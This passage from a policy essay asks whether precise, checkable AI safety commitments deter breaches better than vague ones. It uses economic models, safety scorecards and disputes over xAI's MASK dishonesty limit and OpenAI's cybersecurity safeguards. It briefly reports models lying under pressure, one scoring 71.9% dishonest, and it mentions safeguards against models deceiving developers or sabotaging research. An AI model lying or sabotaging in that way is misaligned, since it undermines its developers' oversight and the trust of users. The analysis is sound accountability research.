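They first suppose that the bank can commit, meaning that it is impossible for the bank to depart from its rule. Transparency then makes no difference, and the bank should choose the tighter instrument. They next suppose that the bank can't commit. As in Kydland and Prescott's example, it now has a reason to surprise people with inflation. The public can deter it only by reacting to high inflation in a way that leaves the bank worse off, for instance by expecting more inflation in future.

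It is harder to make a promise credible when the public can't see what the bank did. Suppose a central bank has promised to aim for 2 per cent inflation but would like to aim for 3, and that shocks to inflation follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the public punishes the bank whenever inflation exceeds 4 per cent, it punishes a cheating bank about 16 per cent of the time (d) and an honest one about 2 per cent of the time (f), a gap of only 0.14. If it instead punishes any inflation above 3 per cent, the gap rises to 0.34, because a cheating bank is punished half the time, but an honest bank is then punished about 16 per cent of the time. The public can strengthen the deterrent only by punishing honest banks more often. If it could see the bank's action directly, it would punish every breach and no honest bank.

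Atkeson and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the two instruments are equally tight and the bank can't commit, for any equilibrium in which the bank uses money growth at least once, there is a better one in which it always uses the exchange rate. The exchange rate is still the better instrument if money growth is slightly tighter. If money growth is much tighter, money growth is better even though it is opaque.

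Three parts of this result carry over to AI companies. The first is that making a promise easy to check is useful only if the company could break it. If a company couldn't release its models without a key held by an outside body, nobody would need to check whether it kept a promise not to release them. Few companies are bound that tightly. A law against breaking a safety framework deters breaches but doesn't make them impossible, so checking still matters.

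Second, vague or opaque promises impose costs on companies that keep them. In the table above, a compliant company loses an average of 20 to false findings under the vague clause, compared with 5 under the precise clause with published results. A company that intends to keep its promise therefore has a selfish reason to write it clearly and publish the evidence.

The third part limits the case for precision. Tightness is always desirable in this analysis, so a threshold that outsiders can check easily but that has little to do with danger could be worse than one that is hard to check but tracks danger well. Transparency here means what the public can observe, not how precisely a rule is worded, so the result supports publishing test results at least as strongly as it supports writing exact thresholds.

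A related paper by Halac and Yared, *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules*, compares judging a central bank by its observable choice of policy with judging it by outcomes such as inflation. In both cases, they find that the best rule is a threshold with the worst available punishment for crossing it. This result may not support bright lines for AI, because the bank in their model has private information about the economy, whereas the worry about vague AI promises is that outsiders will disagree over what the words mean. They also find that judging by outcomes is better only when the bank's information is precise enough. For an AI catastrophe, judging by the outcome would also come too late.

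### When scattered people have to react together

So far L has been a fixed penalty that follows automatically from a finding of breach, but most of the penalties an AI company faces depend on people acting. Customers have to cancel contracts, employees have to leave, and legislators have to vote, and each may hesitate to act alone.

Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) analyses the same difficulty in politics. Officials respect citizens' rights only if it is in their interest, and it is in their interest only if enough citizens would resist a violation together. Weingast therefore treats policing rights as a coordination problem among citizens, which is hard to solve because their situations differ. His *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005) begins with the simplest case, a sovereign and two citizens.

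Suppose an AI company has two large customers, and each would lose 3 by leaving. If both leave after the company breaks a safety promise, the company makes its conduct safer and each customer gains 8 from the change, for a net gain of 5. If only one leaves, the company does not change, and that customer loses 3. A customer who is sure the company broke its promise should therefore leave only if the chance of the other leaving is above three in eight, or 37.5 per cent.

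Suppose that, under a vague clause, each customer independently has a one in three chance of concluding that the company broke its promise. A convinced customer then sees at most a 33 per cent chance that the other will leave, and stays. Even if both are convinced, neither leaves. If a precise clause gives each a 90 per cent chance of seeing a breach, both can leave with some confidence that they won't be alone. Vagueness can therefore do more damage than the earlier calculation suggests, because it makes people less likely to recognise a breach and also discourages those who do from acting.

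PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* (2022), an explainer that recommends several of Weingast's papers, applies this reasoning to England's Glorious Revolution. After Parliament deposed James II, it passed a Bill of Rights that set out what the crown could and couldn't do. Citizens could then recognise a violation, agree that it was one and act on it, and later kings believed they had to respect those limits to keep the throne. This account is very compressed. Parliament had also just removed a king, which must have made the threat of removal more believable than any wording could.

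Clear wording doesn't guarantee a joint reaction either. In the two-customer example, both will stay, even under the precise clause, if each expects the other to stay whatever happens. Such situations have more than one stable outcome, and which one people reach depends on what they expect of each other. Schelling argued that people settle on whichever outcome stands out, which he called a focal point. Myerson argues in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* that political institutions rest on the same effect. A published number could be a focal point for people watching an AI company, but only if they expect others to treat it as one.

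An institution that interprets a vague promise may also make it credible. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, study how ordinary people can enforce rules without a central authority, by withdrawing cooperation or damaging an offender's reputation. They find that people need a shared scheme for deciding what deserves punishment, and an institution that can spell out what the scheme requires. They expect this to work only if the institution is, among other things, clear, open and stable. If a respected regulator or court publicly ruled on a vague promise, it could give scattered customers the same answer at the same time, and r would then be high even though the clause was vague.

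In another paper, on autocrats, Myerson describes a smaller audience. A leader who answers to nobody can recruit only limited support, because supporters expect the leader to abandon them after victory. The leader does better by organising supporters into a court that could bring the leader down. Members of a court can talk to each other, so they can act together more easily than a scattered public can. An AI company could make itself more believable by giving a small, well-informed group real power over it, whether or not its promises were precise.

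This argument assumes that people want to punish a breach once they recognise it. Levinson warns that naming an enforcer still leaves the question of why the enforcer would act. Citizens whose rights a king has violated have an obvious grievance, but customers of an AI company may be pleased to get a powerful model early, since the danger is uncertain and would mostly fall on other people. Premise 2 should therefore also require that enough outsiders object to a breach.

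### Whether a checkable promise shows good intent

A precise promise might be useful even if it deterred nobody, because of what a company reveals by making it. A careful company would gain nothing from breaking its promise and will keep it. A careless company would gain 90, more than any clause in the table can deter, so it would make the promise only to break it. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, but they will give a reward worth B to a company they believe.

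Making the promise costs the careful company only the risk of a false finding, fL. It costs the careless company the risk of a true one, dL. Only the careful company will make the promise if

fL < B < dL.

B, the value of being believed, has to lie between 20 and 30 under the vague clause, between 5 and 81 under the precise clause with published results, and between 5 and 9 under the precise clause with unpublished results. If B is 40, for example, the careless company will sign the vague clause or the precise clause with unpublished results, but not the precise clause with published results. The widths of these ranges are 10, 76 and 4, the same as the gains that each clause deters, because both depend on the gap between d and f.

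In theory, a company's willingness to make a promise that outsiders can check is evidence of good intent, but this evidence shouldn't be relied on heavily. Where the law requires every large developer to publish a framework, publishing one is not evidence of good intent, though a company could still stand out by promising more than the law requires. A careful company may also avoid precise thresholds for honest reasons. Microsoft could be sincere in arguing that the science is too young for fixed numbers, and choosing qualitative thresholds does not by itself show that a company means to break its word.

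The commitment problem also limits what a signal can show. Even a reliable signal reveals only what a company's leaders intended when they made the promise, not whether they will keep it. The people on the flood plain could have been right to believe that the government meant what it said and still been right to expect the levees.

### Thresholds that cost nothing to promise

A company could also write an exact threshold that it never expects to reach. It might promise to halt if a model can design and release a new pandemic virus entirely without human help, knowing that its models are nowhere near that level. The clause may look strict, but it barely constrains what the company does.

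The objection is right about what such a promise signals. Suppose there is only a 5 per cent chance that the company's models reach the threshold while the promise is in force, and that the company can be found in breach only if they do. The careless company's expected cost of promising then falls from 81 to about 4, so it would make the promise for almost any reward, and outsiders would learn very little from it.

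Precision helps outsiders notice when a threshold is lax. If a company promises to halt when a model scores above 95 per cent on a published test, outsiders can look up how current models score and compare the figure with other companies' thresholds. A threshold of "severe" risk could be strict or lax, and nobody outside the company can tell which. Outsiders who recognise that a threshold is lax can decline to trust the promise. Judging a threshold takes some expertise, because 95 per cent may be demanding on one test and meaningless on another.

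When models improve quickly, a threshold that is easy to promise today may soon become hard to keep. OpenAI published its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in April 2025, and sixteen months later it could no longer rule out that a forthcoming model had crossed it. A promise made when the danger seemed remote is a weak signal of a company's intentions, but it can still restrain the company if outsiders can check it and if breaking or amending it would do the company significant harm.

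## What the safety scorecards measure

Most people who might react to a broken safety promise will never read a safety framework, let alone compare twelve. Several organisations read the frameworks for them and publish scores or grades. A widely reported grade could also help scattered customers and legislators react together, because they would all see the same verdict. But the grade has to reflect something that matters, such as whether outsiders can check a company's promises or whether the company keeps them.

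### How SaferAI scores a framework

The most detailed scorecard is SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, such as whether the company sets a numerical threshold for every risk and whether its managers have a risk committee. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 25 per cent for partial coverage, 50 per cent for moderately good coverage, and 100 per cent only if nothing is missing. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

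The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One researcher initially scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning for every score, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

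No company did well. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24 per cent, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. The benchmark was deliberately demanding, so these low scores don't mean that the companies broke anything they had agreed to.

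A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get only 51 per cent overall. It would get 75 per cent for governance but 28 per cent for risk analysis, the group of criteria that includes thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow risk committees and audits from banks and airlines, whereas good ways to measure AI risk may not exist yet. If so, some thresholds are vague because the science is immature, not because companies are reluctant to make precise commitments. Microsoft gives a similar defence of its own thresholds.

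Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. Meta did best, with 22 per cent, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't specify what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define either part of the phrase.

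Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will decide, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or check whether it kept its word. They think current frameworks are better for helping companies develop their own risk management than for holding them to account. A careful reading of the documents is enough to support this conclusion, because the conclusion is about what companies promised, not what they did.

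### What a number is worth

SaferAI publishes the weight of each criterion, so anyone can work out how much of the score depends on precision. Numerical risk thresholds count for 45 per cent of the mark for risk indicators. Risk indicators count for 30 per cent of the mark for putting a risk tolerance into practice, which is 65 per cent of the mark for analysing risks, which is a quarter of the total:

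0.45 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.022.

A company that went from no numerical thresholds to perfect ones would gain about 2.2 points out of 100. Qualitative thresholds carry the same weight.

Five of the 65 criteria require numbers of some kind, and they make up about 9 per cent of the total. Another four require either precisely defined methods and safeguards or regular testing, bringing the share to about 17 per cent. If a company with the median score of 18 per cent went from zero to full marks on the five numerical criteria, it would rise to about 27 per cent, still well behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

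These figures exclude the lower marks given for discretionary wording, which can affect any criterion. But firm wording isn't always precise. For example, "we will keep risk acceptable" is firm but vague. "We may pause if a model scores above 80 per cent" has an exact trigger, but the word "may" means the company isn't committed to pausing.

More than half of the marks for using numbers are for stating a risk tolerance as a number. The study's example of a good one is less than a 1 per cent chance a year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Outsiders can't observe that probability, so stating it precisely doesn't help them check anything. They could more easily check a promise that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers will succeed, because they could try to trick a released model themselves. The criterion covering such promises makes up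 less than 1 per cent of the total score, and no company scored above 10 per cent on it. The transparency criteria, which cover sharing test results and disclosing risks, make up only 2.5 per cent. SaferAI set out to measure risk management, and its score is a poor guide to how easily the public can check a company.

SaferAI has also lowered a rating because a company became less precise. In October 2024 it cut Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9, on the scale it used at the time, after Anthropic replaced precise thresholds with qualitative ones. SaferAI's ratings then drew on all of a company's public documents, including research papers, so rewriting one policy noticeably lowered a fairly broad assessment. The downgrade reflected a change in wording and didn't show that Anthropic's tests or safeguards had become worse, although outsiders would have found it harder to tell if they had.

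The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers much more discretion. For the fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The Institute took the four indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI. Reviewers gave each company one grade per area and could weight the indicators however they liked. The Institute then averaged their grades. If a reviewer weighted the four framework indicators equally, the one on thresholds would make up about 4 per cent of the company's overall grade (¼ × ⅙).

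Anthropic received a B− for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published a framework but received a D−, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. It argues that without numbers the public has little chance to scrutinise what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. But its own grades don't closely match how precise each company's thresholds are. Anthropic has the best grade despite its qualitative thresholds. The previous edition of the scorecard, from December 2025, credited xAI with quantitative thresholds but found that xAI hadn't specified what it would do after crossing one. Reviewers made the same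 complaint in 2026 and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### Promises and conduct

SaferAI graded only what companies had written, so a company that manages risk well will still score badly if it publishes little, and excellent promises will earn a high score even if the company ignores them. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75 per cent for reporting its risks publicly, the joint highest mark, although they note that it had released Grok 4 without a promised report on test results. They accept that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a careful company with thin documents from a careless one with detailed documents.

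Their criteria also give a company credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is in the right place. A company could earn that credit with clearly defined thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Expert reviewers can sometimes notice this. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised Meta for basing its thresholds on outcomes but objected that the trigger for safeguards was too high. But reviewers seldom have the internal evidence they would need to judge whether a company's safeguards work.

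Easy promises also raise scores. On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider closest to the frontier. The leading developers may have something to learn from these companies. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with weaker models can promise more because they face less pressure to carry out their promises. This possibility makes G42's third place hard to interpret, as does SaferAI's help with the drafting.

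The Future of Life Institute's full index covers some conduct, including the tests that companies ran, their models' performance on safety benchmarks, and reported incidents. But the Institute can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's overall grade of C doesn't reflect how the company handled its Astra model in August.

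*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a scorecard of kept promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. The researchers divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

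The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of protection, not that the company left its models unprotected. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish such evidence, and it may be sensible to withhold some security details, since they could help a thief.

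Fourteen of the sixteen companies also got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they didn't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave Meta its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment didn't specify how much protection was enough.

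### How far raters agree

The White House study also offers a rare measure of how often people agree on whether a vague promise has been kept. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team then settled the differences.

This is less impressive than it looks, because two people who answer yes or no at random will often agree. If each scorer gave credit about 53 per cent of the time, as the final scores did, they would agree by chance about 50 per cent of the time (0.53² + 0.47²). The usual correction measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement they covered:

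(0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51.

They covered about half of it, even though they were colleagues working from the same rubric. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording and differences in how much detail companies published. One commitment, for instance, was to "advancing privacy", with no indication of what would count as an advance. They recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

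This supports premise 3 of the argument for precise rules, that precise wording makes outsiders more likely to reach the same judgement from the evidence they have, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Nearly all the commitments were vague, and the 75.6 per cent is an average across all the indicators, so it doesn't show whether the scorers agreed more often about the clearer ones. A better test would give several readers the same evidence with a vague and a precise version of the same promise.

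SaferAI's scores also required judgement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressing a subject isn't always sharp, and that reasonable evaluators could disagree. They discussed scores until few disagreements remained, so the final scores are consistent but don't show how far apart the first ones were.

Organisations can rank the same two companies in opposite orders. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but Meta ranked below Google DeepMind on three other scorecards. One of the three is AI Lab Watch, a website where Stein-Perlman (2025) scored companies on actions that could reduce catastrophic risk.

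| Scorecard | Main subject | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Wording of frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | Frameworks, weighted as reviewers choose | C | C− |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | Policies, tests, research and incidents | C | D+ |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety actions and public information | 20% | 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence on White House commitments | 77% (Google) | 67% |

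The scorecards disagree mostly because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for describing how its models could cause harm and for its plans to monitor them after release. They marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The broader scorecards also count safety research and published test results, on which Google DeepMind does better. A one-point lead also means little, because moving a company from 25 to 50 per cent on either of SaferAI's two most heavily weighted criteria would change its total by 1.25 points.

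It is more surprising that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers preferred Google DeepMind's framework when they were using SaferAI's own indicators. This may be because they could choose how to weight the indicators. Both companies had also updated their frameworks by then, so the reviewers were reading slightly different documents from the ones SaferAI had rated.

AI Lab Watch depended even more on personal judgement. Stein-Perlman weighted each criterion by its importance for safety and by how much it revealed about a company, and endorsed "the words more than the numbers". One reader commenting on the announcement post, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 per cent was supposed to mean. The question is a fair one for any of these scorecards, because a percentage depends on which criteria the rater chose and how the rater weighted them.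 Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

Conflicting scores make it harder for scattered outsiders to react together. Meta can cite SaferAI's ranking and Google DeepMind can cite the others, and a customer with no time to compare methods may conclude that the experts disagree. However, SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute, and Wang and colleagues all put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places, though not always in the same order.

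### Whether scores change what companies do

A score restrains a company only if the company cares about it. Stelling and colleagues write that research suggests companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. This may well be true of AI companies, but the four works they cite don't establish it, because none is about AI companies. Three concern corporate reputation or the public shaming of corporate offenders, and the fourth is a survey of contraceptive use among Nigerian schoolchildren, presumably cited by mistake.

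The most suggestive case concerns whistleblowing. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. By the 2026 edition Anthropic had published one. The index may have prompted this, but so may California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies and took effect in the meantime. The Institute had also listed the change among improvements that would need "relatively modest effort".

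Companies have been less willing to follow the advice to make their thresholds more precise. After SaferAI's downgrade in 2024, Anthropic didn't restore the old approach across its policy, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind removed its "2x" figure two months after the July 2025 index. The Future of Life Institute reports that the shortage of quantitative thresholds has persisted since earlier editions of its index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the latest grades and describes the wider retreat. Companies might have retreated faster without scorecards, but nearly two years of bad marks for vagueness haven't made their thresholds precise.

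A company can also stop cooperating. xAI had answered the Institute's survey for earlier editions but not in 2026, when it fell from fourth place to seventh. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, blamed the poor grades in the December 2025 edition on a lack of regulation in an interview with Fortune (2025). If he is right, grades alone put too little pressure on companies to improve.

The effect of scores is hard to separate from other influences. Anthropic's first policy predates these scorecards, and Anthropic (2026) credits it with leading rivals to adopt similar frameworks. If so, companies were copying each other. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

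Scorecards may have more effect through the people who use them. Wang and colleagues describe Kogen's research on an older index that rates technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen studied internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index strengthened campaigners' movements by giving them clear, newsworthy information. An AI scorecard could similarly help a legislator by listing promises that companies have not made, which could then be written into law.

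Researchers could test whether scores influence companies directly by checking whether companies later improved the clauses that raters criticised more than similar clauses that raters didn't. SaferAI's scores are detailed enough for this comparison. Even then, a rising score would be ambiguous, because the quickest way for a company to raise its SaferAI score is to rewrite its framework, whether or not it changes anything else.

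## How precise and vague clauses fared in compliance disputes

In at least five public disputes between August 2025 and September 2026, outsiders accused xAI, Google and OpenAI of failing to follow their own safety frameworks. Only xAI's clause contained a number. The others depended on words such as "meaningful", or on capability levels that the company assigns to its own models. Comparing these disputes gives a rough test of premise 3, that precise wording makes outsiders more likely to agree on whether a company broke its promise.

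These disputes are a rough test because watchdogs and journalists chose the cases, so they aren't a representative sample. Suppose companies broke ten precise clauses and ten vague ones, and outsiders noticed nine of the precise breaches but only three of the vague ones. A list of disputes would make precise clauses look three times as likely to be broken. It would also leave out every clause a company followed, and every threshold a company privately decided its model hadn't reached.

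Those private decisions can be hard. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, recalling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but outsiders would have struggled to tell if it had.

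### xAI's limit on lying

xAI published its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) in February and planned to release an updated version within three months. The updated *Risk Management Framework* (2025) took six months, appearing on 20 August. It allowed xAI to deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on a benchmark called MASK. xAI treated a tendency to deceive as one sign that people might lose control of a model.

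MASK measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. To find out what the model believes, the tester then asks it about the mammoths in a neutral setting. The model lied if it has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it under pressure. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lied.

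Critics doubt that the MASK test reveals much about loss of control, but it suits outside checking very well. According to *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, MASK's developers made over 1,000 examples public and ran the test on 30 widely used models. Anyone with access to a released xAI model could run roughly the same test on it.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent for the new coding model. That was almost 22 percentage points over the limit xAI had published six days earlier. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance would typically move such a result by about 1.4 points, so it could not explain the gap.

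xAI didn't mention the limit in the model card. It acknowledged that the rate was higher than for its main model, Grok 4, and suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer every query without a clear intent to do something prohibited. It then argued that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns", since it had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

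This defence has two weaknesses. xAI wrote the limit as a condition for "system deployment", with no exception for coding models. Earlier in the same card, it also said that people could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model, and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater risk when a model acts as an agent, as coding models do, than when it only chats.

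AI Lab Watch, a scorecard site run by Zach Stein-Perlman, pointed out the breach. About three weeks after the framework appeared, the site's blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reported that xAI had not replied to its criticisms. At the end of September, The Information, a technology news outlet, covered the breach under the headline "XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model".

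### How the limit disappeared

xAI's next results were closer to the line. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, the dishonesty rate was 49 per cent for the version that reasons before answering and 46 per cent for the version that doesn't. Both complied. Gallagher describes the first figure as an "honesty rate of 49%", which would mean a dishonesty rate of 51 per cent and a second breach. The mistake is easy to correct because xAI published the figure and defined it.

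When a result is this close to the limit, chance can also affect whether a model passes a bright-line rule. A model with a true dishonesty rate of 49 per cent would score 50 per cent or more on roughly a quarter of fresh sets of 1,000 questions. The rule still gives a definite answer, but scores of 49 and 51 per cent are almost the same evidence about the model, even though one is a pass and the other a failure.

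xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the earlier document, still included the limit on 30 December 2025. By that date at the latest, xAI had also given itself some room to depart from the limit. The company wrote that for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh "the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example was giving a model with dangerous hacking abilities to trusted defenders, which is very different from selling a coding assistant.

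xAI still cited its 2025 framework on 7 April 2026, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, the limit is gone. The company therefore probably dropped it between those two dates. It now promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", and its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In the terms used earlier, xAI replaced a rule with a standard.

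xAI also changed the test. It used a modified version of MASK for Grok 4.20, and by the time of its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July, it had changed the grading so that a model obviously playing a role no longer counted as lying. xAI also described the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, used the same grading.

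| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonesty rate | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.1 (reasoning version) | November 2025 | MASK | 49% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% | Below 50%, on the original test |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Regraded MASK | 0.67% | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Regraded MASK | 1.90% | None |

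The new grading is defensible, since an actor reading a script isn't lying, but it means that the fall from 49 per cent to under 1 per cent can't be read as a fiftyfold gain in honesty. The removal of the limit is also a little puzzling, because Grok 4.5 and 4.6 would easily have met a 50 per cent limit under the new grading, so xAI didn't need to drop it to release them. More likely, xAI rewrote the whole document to satisfy regulators, since the June version borrows much of its terminology from the European Union's code of practice for AI.

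Whatever the reason, outsiders lost something they could use to judge compliance. The dishonesty rate almost tripled between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, and nothing in the framework indicates whether that matters. A limit of, say, 1 per cent on the regraded test would have allowed Grok 4.5 and blocked Grok 4.6.

### A second number in the same framework

xAI's August 2025 framework had another numerical limit, which attracted much less attention. The company would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry. The queries came from an internal benchmark that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The two limits make a useful comparison, because the same company published them on the same day and both were exact. They differed mainly in whether outsiders could run the test.

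xAI reported no result on that benchmark for Grok Code Fast 1. For Grok 4.1 it published something close, which was how often its input filter failed to catch such queries. The filter missed 3 per cent of those about biology and none of those about chemistry. When testers added text meant to trick the filter, it missed 20 per cent and 12 per cent.

These figures don't reveal whether Grok 4.1 met the limit. The clause doesn't specify whether attempts to trick the system count. If they do, the answer also depends on the model, which can refuse a query that gets past the filter. To bring the figure for biology below 5 per cent, it would have had to refuse more than three quarters of the queries that the filter missed:

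0.20 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.05.

xAI may well have met its "1 in 20" limit for restricted queries. The model answered no more than 7 per cent of a broader set of harmful requests, but outsiders can't confirm the rate for the restricted queries. The "1 in 20" limit is as precise as the "1 out of 2" limit. Outsiders could check one promise further than the other because of the tests used and what xAI chose to publish.

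### The wording that OpenAI called ambiguous

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first model it was treating as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The model had passed OpenAI's internal thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI doesn't regard passing them as proof of High capability, but the company could no longer rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

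The Midas Project, a watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, argued that once a model is rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before the company uses the model widely in-house. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research. The group alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place and had therefore violated SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

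OpenAI had largely conceded the facts in its system card. The company monitored how staff used the model internally, but only "asynchronously", so it couldn't stop harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would be inadequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

OpenAI had already set out its defence in the same card, writing that it had "recently realized" the clause's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. It also had no robust way to test for it, and relied on proxies such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

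OpenAI therefore handled two uncertain capabilities in opposite ways. It couldn't prove that the model was High for cybersecurity, so it assumed that the model was. It also couldn't reliably measure the model's autonomy, but it assumed that the model fell short. OpenAI's interpretation also made the clause harder to check, because it added a capability with no settled test to the trigger, which the Midas Project had read as only a publicly announced OpenAI rating.

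Several outsiders rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI didn't entirely invent the doubt about the clause, however. The April 2025 analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed safeguards against misalignment among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but added the word "probably". So a careful reader with no stake in the dispute was slightly unsure about the clause ten months before anyone argued over it. As the Midas Project pointed out, OpenAI could have removed that doubt at any time before the release.

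An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement about autonomy. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The press coverage slightly supports premise 3. The Information stated as fact in its headline that xAI had broken its policy. Fortune, in Nolan's article, reported a watchdog's claim about OpenAI and the company's denial. It later changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the denial higher in the text. Most of the specialists who commented publicly thought that both companies had broken their promises, but a reader who saw only the headlines would have been much surer about xAI. Two articles from different outlets can't prove that the wording of the promises caused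 this difference, but the premise predicts it, and companies have most reason to fear the reaction of general readers.

### Google's Deep Think update

A week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher quotes Google's framework as calling for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

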